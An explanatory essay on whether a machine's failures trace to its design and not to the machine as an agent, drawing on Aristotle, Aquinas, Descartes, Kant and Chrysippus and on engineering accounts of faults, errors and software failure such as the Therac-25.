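# Why a machine's failures are traced to its design and not to the machine as an agent

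## What does the claim say?

One long-standing view holds that when a machine errs or does something nobody intended, the failure comes from its design and not from the machine as an agent. On this view, a machine only carries out what its makers built into it, so a bad result can be traced to their work. Early versions appear in Aristotle's discussion of automatic puppets and Aquinas's discussion of clocks. People now apply the same reasoning to software, vehicles and trained AI models, including machines designed to involve chance. The view combines a claim about causes with a claim about agency, and it is easy to add a claim about blame without noticing.

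Suppose an alarm clock set for seven rings at eight. The clock switches to summer time on dates the factory stored in its memory, but the government has since moved the change to an earlier Sunday, so for a few weeks each spring the clock is an hour behind. Its owner misses her train and says that it was the clock's fault. She could mean either that the old list of dates in the clock made it ring late, or that the clock wronged her, which would be an odd thing to believe seriously about a clock.

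### Fault, failure and agency

The word "fault" is ambiguous. Merriam-Webster's *Fault* includes both a physical or mental flaw and responsibility for wrongdoing or failure in its definition for younger readers. *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* (Adams, 2014) describes how people move between these senses. After a bad outcome they ask what went wrong, which assumes that something did, and then they may say that someone is "at fault" and therefore responsible. Adams treats this as only one way of becoming responsible for a bad outcome. When a machine fails, this shift leads people to look for a "someone" to hold responsible, and the machine is the nearest candidate.

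Engineers use a stricter vocabulary. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. In the clock, the old list is the fault, the wrong hour in memory is the error and the late ring is the failure. The fault is dormant for most of the year. None of these terms implies guilt, and it helps to use "fault" only for the defect.

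The claim about design covers two kinds of failure, which *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) calls dysfunction and misfunction. An artefact dysfunctions when it does not or cannot do what it is supposed to do, like a clock that rings late. A misfunctioning artefact may do its job, but at least occasionally it also has unintended and undesirable effects, like a clock that rings on time but scorches the bedside table.

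On the standard philosophical definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, an artefact is an object that someone intentionally made, by modifying some material, for a purpose. Its function comes from its makers or users. Some cases are unclear, such as a path worn by feet that looks exactly like one laid deliberately, but a machine such as an alarm clock is clearly an artefact. Wood shavings are not artefacts, because the carver did not set out to make them. Intentional work often has unintended results like these, so calling a machine an artefact does not imply that its makers intended everything it does.

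An alarm clock is an automaton, an artefact that goes through its movements without further guidance once started. A hammer is not an automaton because someone has to guide it, so when it breaks a thumb, the person holding it is an obvious person to ask about it. When an alarm clock rings late, it is less obvious whom to ask, because its owner is asleep and its makers are elsewhere.

A moral agent is a being that can act on reasons of its own and so can deserve praise or blame. The legal philosopher Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, takes the basic kind of responsibility to be the ability to answer for oneself by offering a justification or an excuse, whether or not it is a good one. He imagines that A hits B, and B knocks C over. If the blow provoked B into lashing out at C, B had some reason, however poor, and can give it. If B simply toppled onto C, the explanation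 contains no reasons of B's, and B "might as well have been a fridge". The claim is that a machine is always in the position of the fridge. When an alarm clock rings at eight, the explanation consists of dates and stored numbers and includes no reasons of the clock's own.

B still knocked C over when it toppled, so it is causally responsible for C's fall. Causal responsibility means being part of what brought an outcome about, whether or not one deserves blame for it. Young children are causally responsible for many things but lack the general capacities that moral responsibility requires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out. Philosophers usually hold that blameworthiness requires control over the outcome and the ability to foresee it. The clock is causally responsible for the missed train, and defenders of the claim about design don't need to deny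 this.

### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind the claim usually travels as a slogan ("it only does what it was built to do"), which hides its assumptions. Reconstructed in full, it goes like this:

1. What a machine does follows from its build and its inputs.
2. Its build is what its makers chose, or left open.
3. What follows from build and inputs is the machine's own act only if the machine can set or revise its ends in a way its makers did not supply.
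4. No machine can do this.
5. So a machine's failures trace to its design.

Steps 1 and 2 concern where a machine's behaviour comes from, while steps 3 and 4 concern whether any of that behaviour counts as the machine's own doing. The two questions are separate. Somebody might think that a future robot will be an agent and still hold that its failures come from how people built it, just as one can trace a man's temper to his upbringing without denying that he threw the plate.

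The argument also has a gap before step 5, because step 1 mentions inputs and the conclusion does not. If the owner had set the alarm for eight by mistake, the late ring would follow from build and inputs, as step 1 requires, yet it would be strange to trace the failure to the design. The argument therefore needs a further assumption, that a sound design would have coped with the inputs that led to the failure. This is reasonable for some inputs (a clock ought to survive a brief power cut) but too demanding for others.

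How well the claim holds depends heavily on what "design" means. In the narrow sense, a design is a machine's specification or plan. The claim is then false, because a clock with a good design can still fail from a manufacturing defect, such as a badly cut gear. In the wide sense, design includes everything the makers chose or left open: plan, materials, tolerances, training data, objective, testing and the conditions of release. The badly cut gear then counts as a design failure, because someone decided how precisely to cut the gears and how many to inspect.

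The old list of dates shows why the narrow sense is inadequate even for software. The clock met its specification exactly by following that list, but people wanted a clock that tells the time where they live. The definition given by Avižienis and colleagues covers this case, since it allows that a service can also fail because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

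The claim therefore has to use the wide sense of "design". But if every omission counts as design, no failure could fall outside it, and step 5 would be true by definition and useless to an investigator. A sensible limit is to count an omission as part of the design only where the makers had an alternative. The clock's makers could have let owners correct the list, so leaving it fixed was a choice, even if no one at the factory discussed it.

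### Where each step is open to dispute

Step 1 is probably the safest step for clocks, but it is harder to defend for computers. *Can't Software Malfunction?* (de Haas and Houkes, 2025) examines a closely related claim, that every failure of a digital artefact which does not come from the hardware is a design error. It argues that this claim rests on two presuppositions, one of which it calls "complete control". A plain summary of the paper, also titled *Can't software malfunction?* (de Haas, 2025), describes them as the ideas that software is self-contained and that it fixes the behaviour of the machine it runs on. The paper rejects both because modern software and computer architectures are too complex. This is a reason not to trace failures to the program alone. Step 1 can still hold if the build includes the hardware and all the other software, but no single maker controls that build,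 so the difficulty moves to step 2. Chance is a separate problem, because "follows from" may have to mean "follows with some probability".

The inputs also complicate step 1. A machine in use has an environment, in which Avižienis and colleagues include users, maintainers, intruders, the physical world and infrastructure such as power and time signals. Any of these can be the source of an external fault. On their definitions, though, an external fault can harm a system only if the system already has a vulnerability, which they class as an internal fault. This supports the claim about design, but perhaps too easily. If lightning ruins a cheap clock, one can call the clock's lack of surge protection a fault, but most buyers would blame the weather.

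Step 2 uses "its makers" as if they were one person. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists the causes that investigators found: software errors, inadequate testing, bad interface design, exaggerated claims about reliability, overconfidence in the software and poor follow-up on accident reports. Perhaps two of these are matters of design in the narrow sense. Nearly all are in the wide sense, although the handling of accident reports came after release and fits only if design includes the decision to keep a machine in service. One operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's many cryptic error messages and tended to ignore them. Step 2 includes no rule for deciding whether that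 is a fact about the operator or about the interface. The step would be even harder to apply to a machine that learns after its makers have finished with it.

Step 3 makes the dispute philosophical because it sets one standard for agency where others are available. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) uses a much weaker notion of control, on which any action that results from the correct operation of an AI system's program can count as under that system's control. The clock's late ring would then be under the clock's control, since the program ran exactly as written. Control is only one of the paper's conditions for responsibility, which also cover causation and knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing, the philosopher John Sullins sets a stricter standard, requiring that a robot be free of direct control by other agents, appear to act intentionally,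 and fill a role that carries responsibilities. He does not require that its ends come from a source other than its makers. Deborah Johnson denies that computers are moral agents because they have no mental states and no purpose that comes from the freedom to act. Step 3 is roughly in line with Johnson's view, and anyone who starts from Sullins's conditions can reject the argument at that step.

The word "can" in step 4 is ambiguous. It might mean that no existing machine sets or revises its own ends in the required way, or that no machine ever could. According to the entry on computing, last revised in 2023, most philosophers agree that current computers are not moral agents in any sense that would make them morally responsible, but this does not settle whether future machines could be. Daniel Dennett thought it a real possibility that computers would come to have beliefs about their own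 beliefs and thoughts about their own desires, and he suggested that such a system could bear moral responsibility. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue for the stronger reading, on the grounds that a robot's capacities result from engineering and programming, and that this origin undermines the autonomy moral agency needs. If they are right, no advance in capability could refute step 4, because the obstacle is where the capacities came from. Otherwise, step 4 describes only present technology and needs checking again as the technology changes.

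### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

People draw three conclusions from this argument, each stronger than the one before:

- The machine is not to blame.
- The cause of the failure lies in the design.
- The designer is to blame.

The conclusion that the machine is not to blame requires only steps 3 and 4. It would also hold for a clock that was struck by lightning or set to the wrong hour by its owner, because it doesn't specify what caused the failure.

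Saying that the cause lies in the design is a positive claim about a particular failure. It needs steps 1 and 2, the wide sense of design and the extra assumption about inputs, and somebody has to check it against the facts. It holds up well for the late alarm, because the list was out of date and the makers had provided no way to change it.

None of the five steps implies that the designer is to blame, since none mentions what the designer knew or could have done. *Responsibility and automated decision making* (2023), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, describes what it calls the received view, that a person is responsible for something only if she controlled the actions that caused it and was in a position to know what she was doing. The entry on moral responsibility gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect.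 She certainly helped cause the explosion, but whether she is to blame for it is open to doubt.

The two claims are easily combined. In De Haas's summary, the argument he examines attributes every software failure to a design mistake and also blames the engineers. The first claim might be true even of a failure that no engineer could have anticipated. When a machine does harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for blame, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

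The clock's makers fall somewhere in the middle. They could not have known that this government would move this date, but they could have known that governments sometimes do such things. How much that counts is disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* discusses whether blame requires actual awareness that one's conduct is wrong or only the capacity for such awareness. If the capacity is enough, a maker who never considered the question may still be blameworthy. If the government had announced the new date before the clock left the factory, the same list would still have caused the late alarm, but the makers would be much more to blame.

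## What did Aristotle, Aquinas and Descartes say about things moved by built-in design?

The argument combines much older ideas. Aristotle held that a made thing gets its purpose from somebody else, and Aquinas used clocks to show that a thing can move in an orderly way without having a mind. Of the three, only Descartes wrote about machines that go wrong, and he did so briefly, plainly attributing a machine's failure to the way somebody made it.

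### Natural things and made things

In *Physics*, Aristotle separates things that exist by nature from things that have other causes. Animals, plants and the simple bodies (earth, fire, air and water) exist by nature, and each has within itself a source of motion and rest. "Motion" here includes growth and change of quality as well as movement from place to place. A bed or a coat has no such source by virtue of being a bed or a coat. A bed pushed off a balcony falls because of the material it is made of, as a pile of planks would. Aristotle cites Antiphon's example that if someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood, not a bed.

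On Aristotle's account, some of a made thing's behaviour comes from its material and some from its arrangement. A bed rots because it is made of wood, but if it is too short for its owner, that is because of how it was built. Aristotle treats the choice of material as part of the craft too. He says a saw has to be made of iron to do its job, so a toolmaker who picked something softer would have made a mistake in toolmaking. He also notes that two people contribute to a ship's helm. The helmsman knows and prescribes the form it should have, and the maker knows which wood to use and how to work it. This is already close to design in the wide sense, and it includes the user among the designers.

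Automata seem to be a problem for Aristotle's division between natural things, which have an internal source of motion, and artifacts, which do not. A puppet that keeps walking across a table after its owner lets go seems to have such a source. Aristotle allows that some things change themselves only incidentally, as when a doctor cures himself. The cure starts inside the patient, but because he is a doctor, not because he is a patient. This probably doesn't account for the puppet, because a patient who knows no medicine is still a patient, whereas a puppet that cannot move by itself is not an automaton.

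Aristotle thinks one part moves another in animals as well as in puppets, so this does not distinguish them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025), he argued that nothing can strictly set itself in motion, since a mover must be distinct from what it moves. An animal moves itself only in the sense that its soul moves its body. When the animal perceives something it wants, the perception sets off desire, which Aristotle identifies with a heating or chilling in the body, and this produces the force that moves the limbs. Galluzzo (2024), in *Automatic Puppets, Toy Carts, and Robots*, examines the passages where Aristotle discusses automata to see whether such devices break down the line between artificial and living things.

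### How the puppets worked

None of the puppets survives. *Alexander's Metaphysics Commentary and Some Scholastic Understandings of Automata* (Bowe, 2020) collects the modern reconstructions. Malcolm Schofield thinks they were probably wooden figures with hidden mechanisms that started with a single outside motion, such as a pull on a string. Martha Nussbaum pictures strings at each limb or joint and a system of cables, pegs or both. In her reconstruction, the puppeteer untied a cable or freed a peg, and the puppet then went through a series of complex movements without further direction. On either account, someone prepares the whole sequence beforehand and one small action releases it.

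Aristotle, in *On the Motion of Animals*, uses these puppets to explain how a tiny change near the heart can move a whole body. An animal's bones are like the puppet's wooden levers, and its tendons are like the strings. A slight shift of the rudder swings a ship's prow a long way, and a slight warming or cooling inside an animal can likewise make it blush or shiver. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, the comparison shows that the process happens quickly and automatically in a body suited to it. The soul does not have to attend to every joint, just as a city with good laws does not need its king in every office.

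Aristotle then says how animals differ from puppets. A puppet's parts do not change in quality, while an animal's parts swell with heat and shrink with cold. Sensations and ideas cause these changes, which is why people shudder at a mere thought. This is a fair description of how a dog differs from a wooden puppet, but it does not separate animals from machines in general, because the metal strip in an old thermostat also bends as the room warms.

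The same passage includes a toy wagon. A child riding it drives it straight ahead, but it goes in a circle because its wheels are of unequal size and the smaller one acts as a centre. Aristotle does not say that the wagon has gone wrong, and the toymaker may well have wanted it to circle. The example still illustrates the claim about design, because the child's push explains why the wagon moves and the wheels explain why it turns, without any decision by the wagon. Whether the turn is a failure depends on what the toymaker or the child wanted, which cannot be learned by measuring the wheels.

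Aristotle returns to the puppets in *On the Generation of Animals* to explain what forms the parts of an embryo. An outside cause seems impossible, because it would have to touch the parts it makes. Nor can a part already in the semen make the others, since the parent makes the semen before any parts exist. Aristotle's solution is that A can move B and B can move C. The parts of an automaton have a kind of potential for motion while they are at rest, and when something moves the first part, the next one moves at once. Whoever started it therefore moves the last part without touching it, "by having touched one previously". Aristotle argues that the father forms the embryo in the same way.

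Here Aristotle comes nearest to explaining how a person who is no longer present can be the source of what a machine is doing. But the person who releases the puppet by touching it need not have built it. In the case of the alarm clock, the owner sets it but strangers made it, and the claim about design requires the source to be the people who made it. A remark later in the chapter fits the claim better. Aristotle says that heat can soften or harden iron, but what makes it a sword is the movement of the smith's tools, which carries the principle of the craft. The craft gives the sword its form but exists in the smith, whereas the movement of nature exists in the growing thing itself.

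Aristotle imagines his most ambitious automata in the first book of the *Politics*, where he supposes that every tool could do its own work, either on command or by anticipating what its owner wanted. He compares such tools to the statues of Daedalus and the tripods of Hephaestus, which enter the gods' assembly by themselves. He says that if shuttles wove and plectrums played the lyre unaided, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves, but he does not consider who would be responsible if the tools did their work badly.

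Galluzzo concludes from these passages that Aristotle's distinction between living and artificial things holds. On his reading, an artefact has no purpose of its own. Its end and function depend on the interests of whoever made it, even if it is a complicated automaton. The distinction therefore no longer rests on where the motion starts. Even if a puppet's strings are inside it, it walks for the showman's sake. If it topples over, it fails only by the showman's standard, whereas a lame dog is worse off as a dog, whatever anyone wanted from it.

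This is probably Aristotle's most useful contribution to the argument, because step 3 depends on whose ends a machine serves. The *Politics* also shows how the idea can go wrong. The passage about shuttles is part of a defence of slavery, in which Aristotle counts slaves as living tools, though they had purposes of their own. To show that something lacks ends of its own, one therefore has to examine the thing itself, because its owner's use of it as a tool is not enough evidence.

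### A passage that Aquinas read differently

Aristotle mentions puppets again at the start of the *Metaphysics*, where he says that people begin to inquire because they wonder that things are as they are. His examples are self-moving marionettes, the solstices and the fact that no unit, however small, measures both the side and the diagonal of a square. Once people learn the cause, they would be surprised if things were otherwise. In the lines that Bowe quotes, Aristotle says that nothing would surprise a geometer as much as a diagonal that turned out to be measurable. By the same reasoning, someone who knew how a puppet's strings worked would be surprised only if the puppet stood still, and would presumably look for the cause in the strings.

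Bowe's main finding is that Aquinas and his teacher Albert the Great did not think this passage referred to puppets. The Greek word *automaton* can also mean something that happens by itself, and Aristotle uses it that way for events such as a tripod falling and landing on its feet. William of Moerbeke's Latin translation kept the word as *automata*. Aquinas took it to mean things that seem to happen mysteriously by chance, and Albert mentioned automata together with prodigies such as a sixth finger.

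They might have read it differently if they had known the commentary by Alexander of Aphrodisias, an earlier Greek reader of Aristotle. He describes toys, exhibited by makers of such marvels, that seem to move by their own power. But of the manuscripts that Bowe discusses, only two are as old as the thirteenth century, and both were in Constantinople. Bowe argues that the chance reading does not fit Aristotle's example, because a coincidence of two unrelated purposes has no definite cause to discover, while a toy's movement is caused by a mechanism that somebody built and then hid.

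The two readings have opposite consequences for tracing a machine's failures to its design. If a marionette's dance were a coincidence, there would be no plan behind it to fault. Bowe's result also means that although Aquinas thought the movements of a machine such as a clock reveal its maker, he did not learn this from Aristotle's passage on marionettes.

### Mistakes in craft and in nature

In the second book of the *Physics*, Aristotle defends the view that nature acts for ends. His opponents suggest that teeth and other useful parts might have come about by necessity, with the badly formed creatures dying out. Deformed animals seem to support them. Aristotle replies that a grammarian sometimes miswrites a word and a doctor sometimes pours out the wrong dose, yet nobody concludes that writing and medicine have no purpose. A mistake is possible only where somebody was attempting something.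 Deformed animals are therefore failed attempts, and Aristotle supposes that they arise when some principle corresponding to the seed has become corrupt.

Aristotle traces a bad result in animals to something wrong at its origin, in the seed. This resembles tracing a machine's failures to its design, with the seed in place of the plan. But his examples from the crafts are errors the craftsman makes while working, such as a doctor giving the wrong dose. He does not discuss a product that malfunctions after it leaves the workshop, which is the case the claim about design concerns.

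He also repeatedly says that nature reaches its end if nothing gets in the way. In *An Aristotelian Essay on Error*, Apostle applies this to both nature and thought. Nature always acts in the same way unless something impedes it, while thought can miss its intended end or simply be false. Apostle leaves open whether the cause of an error is matter, ignorance or some other agent. If an alarm clock goes off late, the steel might be poor, the makers might not have known the new date, or a child might have been playing with the buttons. Of these causes, only the child's interference is clearly outside the design.

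Aristotle also says in this part of the *Physics* that a craft does not deliberate, and that if the shipbuilder's craft were in the wood, the wood would produce ships by nature. This suggests that he would treat a machine as a natural thing only if it contained the craft that made it. An alarm clock contains some results of the clockmaker's craft, such as its gears and its list of dates, but not the craft itself, since it cannot make another clock.

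In the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that in a craft, someone who errs willingly is preferable to someone who errs unwillingly, but that the reverse is true of practical wisdom and the virtues. For example, a grammarian who misspells a word as a joke still knows how to spell, but a person who cheats a friend on purpose is worse than one who does so by accident.

A clockmaker who builds a slow clock because he miscounted the teeth on a gear is a poor clockmaker. If he gets the number wrong on purpose, to spite the customer, he may be an excellent clockmaker and a bad man. In both cases, the same gear explains why the clock is slow. Aristotle was comparing kinds of excellence, not discussing product liability, but his distinction gives a good reason not to judge the maker from the machine's fault alone.

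### Aquinas's clock and the crooked leg

In the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether choice is to be found in irrational animals*, Aquinas considers a hound that is chasing a stag and comes to a crossroads. It sniffs at two of the roads, finds no scent, and takes the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas denies that it reasoned or chose. He says that a mover's power shows in the movement of the thing it moves. An arrow flies straight at the target as if it had reason to direct it, but the reason belongs to the archer. Likewise, the reason shown in the movements of clocks and all other machines belongs to the people who made them. Aquinas holds that natural things are related to God's art as artificial things are to human art, so the hound's cleverness is evidence of God's reason and not of its own. He adds, as a sign that animals do not choose, that all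 animals of one kind act in the same way.

Aquinas's account supports the claim that a machine is not an agent. It less clearly supports tracing failures to the maker, because Aquinas mentions only arrows that hit and clocks that keep order. An arrow that flies crookedly does not necessarily show that the archer lacked skill, since the shaft may have warped or the wind may have picked up. Aquinas holds that order of this kind needs an intelligent source, but almost anything can cause disorder. An investigator therefore cannot conclude from his examples that the maker's mind explains a machine's failures just because it explains why the machine works.

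In *Whether there is anything voluntary in irrational animals*, Aquinas says that a voluntary act must have its source inside the agent and involve some knowledge of the end. Animals have this knowledge imperfectly, because they are aware of the thing they are pursuing but not of it as an end to which other things are means. Human beings can deliberate about ends and means, so they can act in a fully voluntary way, and only fully voluntary acts lead to praise and blame. A clock has no awareness of any end, so its movements are not voluntary even in the imperfect sense that an animal's are.

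Aquinas's standard for agency nevertheless differs from the one in step 3, which concerns setting or revising one's ends. In the wider discussion *Choice, which is an act of the will*, he holds that people choose means but not their last end, happiness, which everyone necessarily wills. Lesser ends can be open to choice when they serve something further. A physician, as a physician, does not choose whether to aim at health, but someone responsible for a person's soul might. For Aquinas, human choice is free because reason can find something good and something lacking in any particular option, so the will can go either way. If "ends" in step 3 includes the last end, the step requires more than Aquinas thinks human beings have. A defender of the argument who wants his support would do better to ask whether a machine can weigh options.

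Aquinas also discusses the bodies in which angels appear, which resemble a humanoid machine more than a clock does. Raffray (2019) draws attention to this account in *Saint Thomas d'Aquin contre les robots*, an article that uses Aquinas to question the idea of intelligent machines. On this account, an angel condenses air into the shape of a person and moves it from outside, as a pilot moves a ship. When the archangel Raphael travels with the young Tobias and gives him good advice, the body appears to do everything a human companion would. Aquinas denies that the body is alive or thinks, because life requires an inner source of movement. The advice is therefore Raphael's, and presumably bad advice would have been too. But Raphael is there the whole time, which makes the body more like a glove puppet than an automaton, so the case tells us little about a machine that runs in its maker's absence.

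Aquinas deals directly with failure in the first part of the *Summa*, where he asks whether God is the cause of evil. He replies that the movement in a limp comes from the walker's power to move, while the crookedness comes from the bent leg. Likewise, the being and activity in a bad action come from God, but the defect comes only from the imperfect cause through which God acts.

So Aquinas does trace a failure to the structure of the thing that fails, but he does this to avoid tracing it to the maker, which is the reverse of what the claim about design does. The comparison works for a walker, who did not make his own leg. It works less well for a clockmaker who cut the bad gear himself, or for God, who on Aquinas's view made the leg too. Aquinas answers in the same article that the order of the universe requires some things that can fail and sometimes do, so in causing that order God causes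 their breakdown incidentally. A manufacturer who accepts that a few clocks in every thousand will be defective could say something similar. The failures would then trace back to the maker's decision, and the remaining question would be whether that decision was good.

### Descartes's badly made clock

In the Sixth Meditation of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), Descartes says that a clock made of wheels and weights observes all the laws of nature just as exactly when it is badly made and tells the wrong time as when it satisfies its maker in every way. He assumes that the clock tells the wrong time because it is badly made. This applies at least the causal part of the claim about failures to an actual kind of machine, though he mentions it only on the way to another point.

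Every wheel in a bad clock still turns as its shape and the pull of the weights require, and a complete physical description of the clock would not include the word "wrong". People call it a bad clock because they compare it with the clock its maker wanted. Descartes says that when someone describes such a clock as departing from its nature, "nature" is only a label that depends on this comparison and refers to nothing in the clock itself.

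This is strong support for step 1, at least for clocks. It also removes the idea that a machine which fails has lapsed, like a guard who falls asleep on duty. But it leaves open whose wishes count. Descartes measures the clock against its maker's wishes, and by that measure the alarm clock with the old list of dates did not fail. Its owner would agree with Aristotle's helmsman that the user has a say in what a thing is for.

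Descartes also gives up part of Aristotle's contrast. He goes on to consider the human body as a machine of bones, nerves and muscles, and takes the case of a man with dropsy, whose throat is dry although drinking will harm him. Considered purely as a mechanism, the man's body is no more in error than the clock. For Aristotle, a sick animal falls short of an end of its own. Descartes finds a real error only when he considers the mind and body together, because then there is someone whom the thirst misleads. (He gives a separate account of mistaken judgements, which he puts down to the way people use their will.)

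In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant rejects the view that an action is free if its causes lie inside the agent, for instance in the agent's own thoughts and desires. He objects that by this standard one could call the movement of a clock's hands free, since nothing outside has to push them. He compares this sort of freedom to that of a turnspit, a device for rotating meat over a fire, which also moves by itself once someone has wound it up. For Kant, if every state follows from an earlier one that is no longer in the agent's power, the agent lacks the freedom that morality needs, whether those states are physical or mental.

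Kant therefore supplies a reason for step 3: an internal cause is not enough to make a thing's movements its own acts. He takes it as obvious that a turnspit is not free, and he uses the example against people whose notion of human freedom is too weak. He does not discuss what to conclude when a turnspit fails.

### Chrysippus and the rolling cylinder

About two thousand years before Kant, the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus defended nearly the opposite view of inner causes. His own writings on the subject are lost, but Cicero in *On Fate* and Aulus Gellius in *Attic Nights* report his argument. The Stoics believed that everything happens by fate, and their critics replied that nobody would then deserve praise or blame. Chrysippus asked them to think of someone pushing a cylinder down a slope. The push starts it moving, but it keeps rolling because of its own shape. In the same way, he said,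 fate supplies an impression, such as the sight of an unguarded purse, but the act is the person's own because whether he goes along with the impression depends on the kind of mind he has.

Chrysippus's cylinder and Aristotle's toy wagon are mechanically very similar. Someone pushes each of them, and its shape determines how it travels. Aristotle's example seems to leave nothing for the wagon itself to have done, but Chrysippus treats what comes from a thing's own shape as belonging to that thing. Applied to the alarm clock, this suggests that the owner only pressed a button, and that the clock rang at eight because of how it is built. The failure would then be the clock's own in a fairly strong sense.

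The obvious reply to Chrysippus is to ask who gave the cylinder its shape. If a wooden roller veers left because one end is thicker, its owner will take it back to the man who turned it on the lathe. The roller veered because of its shape and because of how he made it. Both explanations describe the same cause, but the claim about design traces it one step further back than Chrysippus does, from the shape to the maker.

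That reply shows that the roller's failure traces to its maker, but not that the veering stops being the roller's own, since the thick end still causes it, whoever put it there. Chrysippus also does not need to blame rollers, because on his account a blameworthy act requires assent to an impression, and a roller has no impressions. A defender of the claim about design can accept this and excuse the clock for the same reason, since nothing in it gives or withholds assent. Excusing the clock merely because someone else shaped it would be riskier, because the Stoics thought that fate had shaped people's characters too.

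## How is a failure traced back to the design?

The owner of the wooden roller could easily trace its fault, because he could see the thick end and knew who had turned the wood. With most machines, an investigator has to work backwards through several stages, and may find that the cause was a worn part, a bad repair or a careless user instead of the design.

### From the failure back to the fault

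Avižienis and colleagues describe faults, errors and failures as a chain. A fault stays dormant until some input or condition activates it. The resulting error may produce others as the machine keeps running, and the machine fails only if an error reaches the service it delivers to a user.

A fault can be easy to miss even in a very short program. Floridi and colleagues imagine a programmer who means to multiply two numbers but writes a program that adds them. The program returns 8 instead of 15 when given 3 and 5, but correctly returns 4 when given 2 and 2. The fault is there both times, but a tester who tried only 2 and 2 would miss it.

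Errors can also disappear before they cause a failure. The machine may overwrite a wrong value before using it, or a backup component may supply the right one. A long record without failures therefore doesn't prove that a machine has no faults.

Investigators have to work backward from the failure, which makes the fault harder to find. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults left in large programs are "elusive". They become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, so investigators can't reproduce the failure on demand. A failure caused by a passing hardware disturbance looks much the same. Often several faults have combined, and investigators have to judge which to name as the cause.

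The chain also has no natural end. When a component fails, its failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. In the alarm clock, the part that keeps the time passes a wrong hour to the part that sounds the alarm, which then works correctly on bad information. The chain continues beyond the clock. Perhaps the factory stored a fixed list of dates because a manager wanted to save money on buttons. Someone who wants to prevent the next failure will usually stop at whatever people can most easily change, while Chrysippus stopped at the cylinder's shape because he was asking a different question.

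### Where faults come from

Avižienis and colleagues sort faults by eight two-way distinctions, such as whether a fault arose during development or use, and whether a person caused it. Of the 256 possible combinations, they consider 31 likely. To decide whether a failure traces to the design, it is enough to know whether the fault entered through specification, construction, wear, maintenance or use.

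A specification can be wrong because it leaves something out. Floridi and colleagues give a short program that calculates the factorial of an integer. A factorial is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to the given number, so the factorial of 4 is 24. Negative integers have no factorial. The program counts down from the number it receives until it reaches zero, so if someone enters −1, it goes on to −2 and −3 and never reaches zero. The code correctly follows its specification, which doesn't cover negative numbers.

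The badly cut gear is a construction fault. Avižienis and colleagues class production defects as natural faults, together with deterioration and radiation, because they arise without human participation. The gear can also count as a design failure in the wide sense because, although nobody decided to spoil this particular gear, somebody decided how many spoiled gears the factory would let through.

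Wear is the most obvious way for a machine to fail without a mistake in its design. A program's instructions don't wear out, but a running program can still get worse over time. In what engineers call software aging, the program gradually uses up memory that it never releases, or accumulates small rounding errors, until it slows down or fails. Avižienis and colleagues trace this to development faults. An investigator who noticed only the gradual decline might mistakenly look for a worn part.

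They count every modification after a machine enters service as maintenance, and they treat maintenance as a form of development. A bad update ten years after the sale is therefore a development fault, even if the original makers had nothing to do with it. Faults of use include wrong settings and failures to follow procedures. Sometimes an operator departs from a procedure on purpose, to deal with an unforeseen situation, without realising the harm this could do.

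Makers also introduce faults through deliberate decisions that aren't meant to cause harm, usually to make a machine faster, cheaper or easier to use. Avižienis and colleagues point out that people often recognise these decisions as faults only after a failure.

### Turing's two kinds of error

When discussing whether machines could think, Turing (1950) considered the objection that machines cannot make mistakes, which he thought confused two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how its makers designed it. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine's output is false, which is possible only if people attach a meaning to that output. A machine with no faults can still make an error of conclusion, for example by repeatedly typing "0 = 1".

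Turing suggested that philosophers like to ignore errors of functioning. They discuss "abstract machines", mathematical fictions that by definition always work as designed. In that sense machines never make mistakes, but a machine that types "0 = 1" has still produced a false equation.

An investigator can use his distinction early on to check whether the machine departed from its design. A clock with a slipping gear did, so its design may be good. The clock with the old list of dates followed its design and still showed seven o'clock at eight. That was an error of conclusion, and testing the clock's parts would have found nothing broken.

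### Can a program break down?

Floridi and colleagues go further and argue that a program cannot break down in the way a worn part can. They say an individual artefact dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect from artefacts of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth will usually start the engine, but it fails whenever the gap lines up with the flywheel. Other motors of the same model don't do this, so this one is dysfunctional. A cheap dart gun that misses no more often than others of its type is not dysfunctional, even if it is disappointing.

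Copies of a program all contain the same instructions, so on sound hardware no copy can do worse than the rest. If the programmer wrote addition instead of multiplication, every copy adds, and each is strictly speaking a perfectly good adding program. If a scratch on a disc corrupts an instruction, Floridi and colleagues are inclined to attribute the failure to the hardware, though they admit that this is debatable. A correct program can also go wrong because of a bug in the compiler, the program that translates the programmer's text into machine instructions. The fault then lies in the compiler, which someone also wrote.

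Floridi and colleagues also trace harmful side effects of software to its design. In 2008, an update to the online game *EVE Online* used a file with the same name as one the operating system needed to start up, and several thousand computers would not start. They attribute this failure to the design because every copy of the update had the same defect. They conclude that apparent malfunctions of software are always errors of design or specification.

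If software faults are design faults, tracing a software failure differs from tracing a mechanical one. When a gearbox breaks, an investigator asks how old that gearbox is, who serviced it and how its owner drove. For a software failure, the investigator examines the design that all copies share. If one copy fails while identical copies run well elsewhere, the investigator should look for a difference in hardware, settings or inputs. Even then the program may be at fault, since an unusual input may have activated a fault that lies dormant in every copy.

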